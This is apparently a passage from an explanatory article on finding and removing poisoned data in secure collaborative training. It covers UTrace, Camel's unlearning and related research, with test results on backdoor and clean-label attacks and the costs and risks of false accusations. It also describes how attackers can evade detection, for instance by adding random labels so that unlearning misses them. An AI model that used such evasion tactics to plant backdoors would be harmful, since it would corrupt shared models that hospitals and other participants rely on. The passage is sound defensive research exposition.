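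In the image example, a bug inverts the pixels on some phones, and a classifier of handwritten characters does badly on them. The engineers train one generator on the phones where the classifier works well and another on the phones where it works badly. If the second generator produces characters with light and dark swapped, the engineers have found the bug without seeing anyone's handwriting.

In the text case, a preprocessing bug joins two words, so "i have" becomes a single unknown word. The generator learns to produce words missing from the main model's vocabulary. On text from a programmers' website, these are normally technical terms such as "regex". The table shows how many times per 1,000 words the generator would produce two such words.

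| Text affected by the bug | "regex" | "i have" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | Below 1.6 |
| 1% | 5.2 | Below 1.6 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 100% | Below 3.6 | 27.5 |

At 10%, "i have" is the most common unknown word, so the bug is obvious, but at 1%, none of the 20 most common is a joined pair. A rough calculation from the other rows puts "i have" at about one word in 1,000, so an engineer would have to read well past the top of the list to find it.

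Rare attacks are much harder to find. If 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned (about the proportion in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment), even a perfect generator would produce only one poisoned document in every 620,000. Differential privacy makes this worse, because it is designed to hide anything that only a few people contribute. The engineers must also recognise the poison, which is hard in a clean-label attack because the poisoned pictures look normal.

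Google's later enclave system for finding new words on its keyboard could probably do much of what the generator did in the text case. If enough phones produced the joined pair, it should appear among the new words. The system has the same limitation, though, because it looks for words that many people type and would miss those that only a few do.

### Tracing one wrong prediction

Sometimes the first sign of poison is one bad result, such as an obvious pneumonia that the model labels "healthy". If the training data are readable, an investigator can trace that result back to the poisoned data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues) does this by clustering the data repeatedly, which is very slow on secret-shared data.

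Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to do the tracing under MPC. It starts from one wrong prediction and ranks the data holders by how much their examples seem to have contributed to it. It relies on the fact that a training step on one example moves the model's parameters against that example's gradient. If the wrong prediction has a gradient in a similar direction, the same step also makes the wrong answer more likely.

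Let $\hat z$ be the input together with the wrong label that the model gave it, and $z$ a training example. During training, the servers save the model at a number of checkpoints $t$, with parameters $\theta_t$ and step size $\eta_t$. The score of $z$ adds up the cosines of the angles between the two gradients:

$$I(z,\hat z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\,\frac{\langle \nabla\ell(\theta_t;z),\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\rVert}$$

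The cosine divides by the gradients' lengths, so it depends only on their direction. This matters because a model that has learned a backdoor well has a very low loss on the poisoned examples, which makes their gradients short.

A data holder's score is the average of its $k$ highest-scoring examples, with $k = 32$ for most of the tests. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 examples, of which 32 are poisoned and score 0.9 each, while the rest average zero. The average over all its examples is only 0.006, but the average of its top 32 is 0.9, which stands out if an honest hospital's top 32 average 0.5. If only eight examples were poisoned and the next 24 averaged 0.5, the hospital's score would be (8 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.5)/32 = 0.6, which is much harder to distinguish from the honest hospital's score.

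The best $k$ therefore depends on the attack, which nobody has identified yet. When four data holders had planted a simple backdoor, UTrace detected nearly all of them with $k = 32$ but fewer than 40% with $k = 64$. For another attack, $k = 256$ worked best.

### Keeping the example scores hidden

The servers compute this on shares and reveal only the ranking of the data holders. To save time, they first score every example with the dot product of the gradients, without dividing by their lengths. They sort these rough scores, keep the top 512 for each data holder, and compute the cosines only for those. Each score is sorted together with the other numbers that the servers will need, so they can continue with the first 512 rows without learning which examples these are. This shortcut failed on text, where the rough scores missed the relevant examples.

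Storing every gradient would take too much space. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, the tests used 50 checkpoints, and the network has about 11 million parameters, so at eight bytes per number the gradients would fill more than 200 TB. UTrace keeps only the gradients of the network's last layer or two and compresses them with random projections, in these tests to 64 numbers per picture and checkpoint. That takes 50,000 × 50 × 64 × 8 bytes, or about 1.3 GB. The 50 saved models take around 4.5 GB more. Storing the gradients and models as secret shares multiplies both figures.

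With the compressed gradients, data holders also do not need to supply their data again for a trace, so a hospital can delete its records from the system after training, as the law may require.

### Removing one data holder at a time

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022), a paper on audits for secure training, describes an earlier tool, Camel. Camel instead estimates whether the model would still make the wrong prediction without a given data holder's examples. Retraining the model once for every data holder would take too long, so Camel uses approximate unlearning. It trains the finished model a little further so that it treats all labels as equally likely for one data holder's examples. If this sharply raises the loss on the wrong prediction, that data holder becomes a suspect.

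The method works less well when several data holders share the poison, because removing one of them leaves the others' poison in place. Rose and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible, the best model stays the same whatever the proportions of the two, as long as some poison remains. Full retraining without one of four attackers could therefore produce the same model.

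Approximate unlearning does somewhat better, because it actively teaches the model to doubt the removed examples. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the attacker's label on a triggered input, $C$ the number of classes, and $r$ the share of all the poison that one data holder supplied. In Rose and colleagues' simplified analysis, unlearning that data holder changes the probability to

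$$p' = p + r\left(\frac{1}{C} - p\right)$$

With ten classes and $p = 0.99$, unlearning the only attacker lowers the probability to 0.1. Unlearning one of four equal attackers lowers it only to 0.77, but the loss still rises from 0.01 to 0.26, which Camel may detect. However, an attacker can put many random labels among the poisoned examples, so that $p$ is only 0.2. Unlearning one of four attackers then lowers it to 0.175 and raises the loss from 1.61 to 1.74, which is easy to miss.

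### What the tests found

Rose and colleagues tried ten kinds of attack on four datasets: CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, film reviews (SST-2) and features of malicious programs (EMBER). One to four of the ten data holders were malicious. The table shows the share of malicious holders that each method flagged, with thresholds meant to flag an honest holder 0.1% of the time.

| Attack | UTrace, 1 malicious | UTrace, 4 malicious | Unlearning, 1 malicious | Unlearning, 4 malicious |
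|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trigger and wrong labels | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger that changes every class, with random labels | 99.8% | 90% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels for a group of similar pictures | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack on one picture | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label backdoor | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |
| SST-2, reviews rewritten in biblical style | 100% | 85% | 86% | 5% |
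| EMBER, trigger in randomly chosen features | 33% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| EMBER, trigger in influential features | 100% | 98% | 100% | 6% |

UTrace usually did better than the unlearning method when four data holders shared the poison, and it stayed closer to its intended false alarm rate. On the first attack in the table, the unlearning method flagged up to 2.5% of honest data holders, because small differences in a very low loss are hard to calibrate. On the second attack, with one culprit, its ranking was barely better than a random order.

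Both methods did badly against clean-label attacks, but a ranking can be useful even when no score passes the threshold. In the clean-label attack on one picture, UTrace ranked a malicious data holder first every time, even when there were four of them. An investigator would know where to look first but wouldn't have enough evidence to accuse anyone.

The tests favoured UTrace in two ways. The data were spread almost evenly among the data holders, so the honest ones resembled one another much more than real hospitals do. Rose and colleagues also designed the random-label attack specifically to defeat unlearning, but did not build a comparable attack against their own method. They suspect one may exist, because poisoned data could change the network's earlier layers without producing last-layer gradients similar to the gradient of the wrong prediction.

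Preparing for a trace takes a long time. On CIFAR-10, with a fast local network, computing the compressed gradients took 374 hours when the servers were assumed to follow the protocol and 1,372 hours when they were not. Camel's preparation took 696 and 2,734 hours, respectively. Rose and colleagues describe the overhead as a fraction of what training requires, but the fraction seems large. Camel's 696 hours covered roughly 50 passes over the data, which suggests that the 30 passes made in training took about 420 hours, not much more than the 374 hours of preparation.

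A single trace then takes 44 to 48 seconds on a local network, or around three and a half minutes with malicious security. Over a slow connection between distant servers, it takes nearly two hours, or more than six with malicious security. Camel is faster, taking 27 seconds on a local network with malicious security, because it only has to run each of its ten prepared models once.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present FLForensics, a similar tool for federated learning, in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. They found that defences used during training often had limited effect when data were very heterogeneous or many data holders were malicious, which is when an operator would most need to trace attacks afterwards.

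### Repairing the model

Once the group knows whose data were bad, the safest repair is to train again without them. By the estimate above, this takes more than two weeks of computing for CIFAR-10 under MPC, and it requires everyone else's data. If the other hospitals have deleted their shares, UTrace can still use the compressed gradients to identify who supplied the bad data, but the group can't train a model from those gradients, which contain only 64 numbers per picture. The group could ask the hospitals to submit their records again, although some may have left the project or lost the right to use them.

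Unlearning tries to avoid the full retraining, but many methods need the remaining data too. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues) presents a method that provably removes the influence of chosen examples. The method adds noise while fine-tuning the model on the remaining data, so a group that has deleted all its training data can't use it.

Another approach is to estimate how far a data holder's examples moved the parameters, then move the parameters back. The exact formula uses the inverse of the curvature matrix $H$, which is also used to appraise datasets. For a model with $d$ parameters, inverting $H$ takes on the order of $d^3$ steps, or $10^{18}$ for a million parameters. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) describes a federated learning method that approximates the result in about $kd$ steps, where $k$ is a small number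 of iterations, or $10^8$ steps for the same model with $k = 100$. Such estimates are most reliable for small changes, so they are less reliable for removing one hospital in ten, which is a large share of the data.

If the servers have kept a model from before the culprit joined, they can return to it, but they lose everything the others have contributed since. In SafeNet the repair is much simpler, because the servers can leave the culprit's model out of the vote.

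Whatever the method, the group has to remove nearly all the poison. If four data holders planted the simple CIFAR-10 backdoor and UTrace catches each of them 95% of the time, the chance of catching all four is about 81%, assuming the misses are independent. If they instead mislabeled a group of similar pictures, that chance is well under 1%. The remaining poison may keep the backdoor working, and rechecking the one reported prediction won't show whether other inputs with the trigger still activate it.

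### The cost of a false accusation

Most wrong predictions are ordinary mistakes. Suppose ten honest hospitals trace 1,000 wrong predictions, and each trace has a 0.1% chance of falsely accusing each hospital. Those 10,000 checks would produce about ten accusations, all of them false. As with rejected updates, the rarer real attackers are, the larger the share of the accused who are innocent.

The hospital with the most unusual patients probably runs the greatest risk of being wrongly blamed. If the model misjudges a patient with a rare disease, the most similar gradients may well come from the only hospital that has treated that disease. Removing that hospital's data would make the model even worse for such patients. The tests on evenly spread data can't show how often this would happen.

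Someone could also deliberately provoke an accusation by inventing a wrong prediction whose gradient resembles a competitor's data. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues present Arc, a system that cryptographically links training, predictions and audits, so an accuser has to start from a prediction the trained model really made. But the accuser can still choose which real prediction to use, and cryptography can't establish that the model's answer was medically wrong.

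A trace can also reveal private information when nobody is at fault. If someone requests a trace of one patient's X-ray, the hospital at the top of the ranking may be the one that treated the patient. The group should limit who can request a trace and how often, and could give the first result only to the hospital concerned. The servers could show that hospital which of its examples scored highest, and its doctors could review them. They might find a planted image, a mislabelled batch from a faulty scanner, or correct records of patients whom no other hospital has seen.
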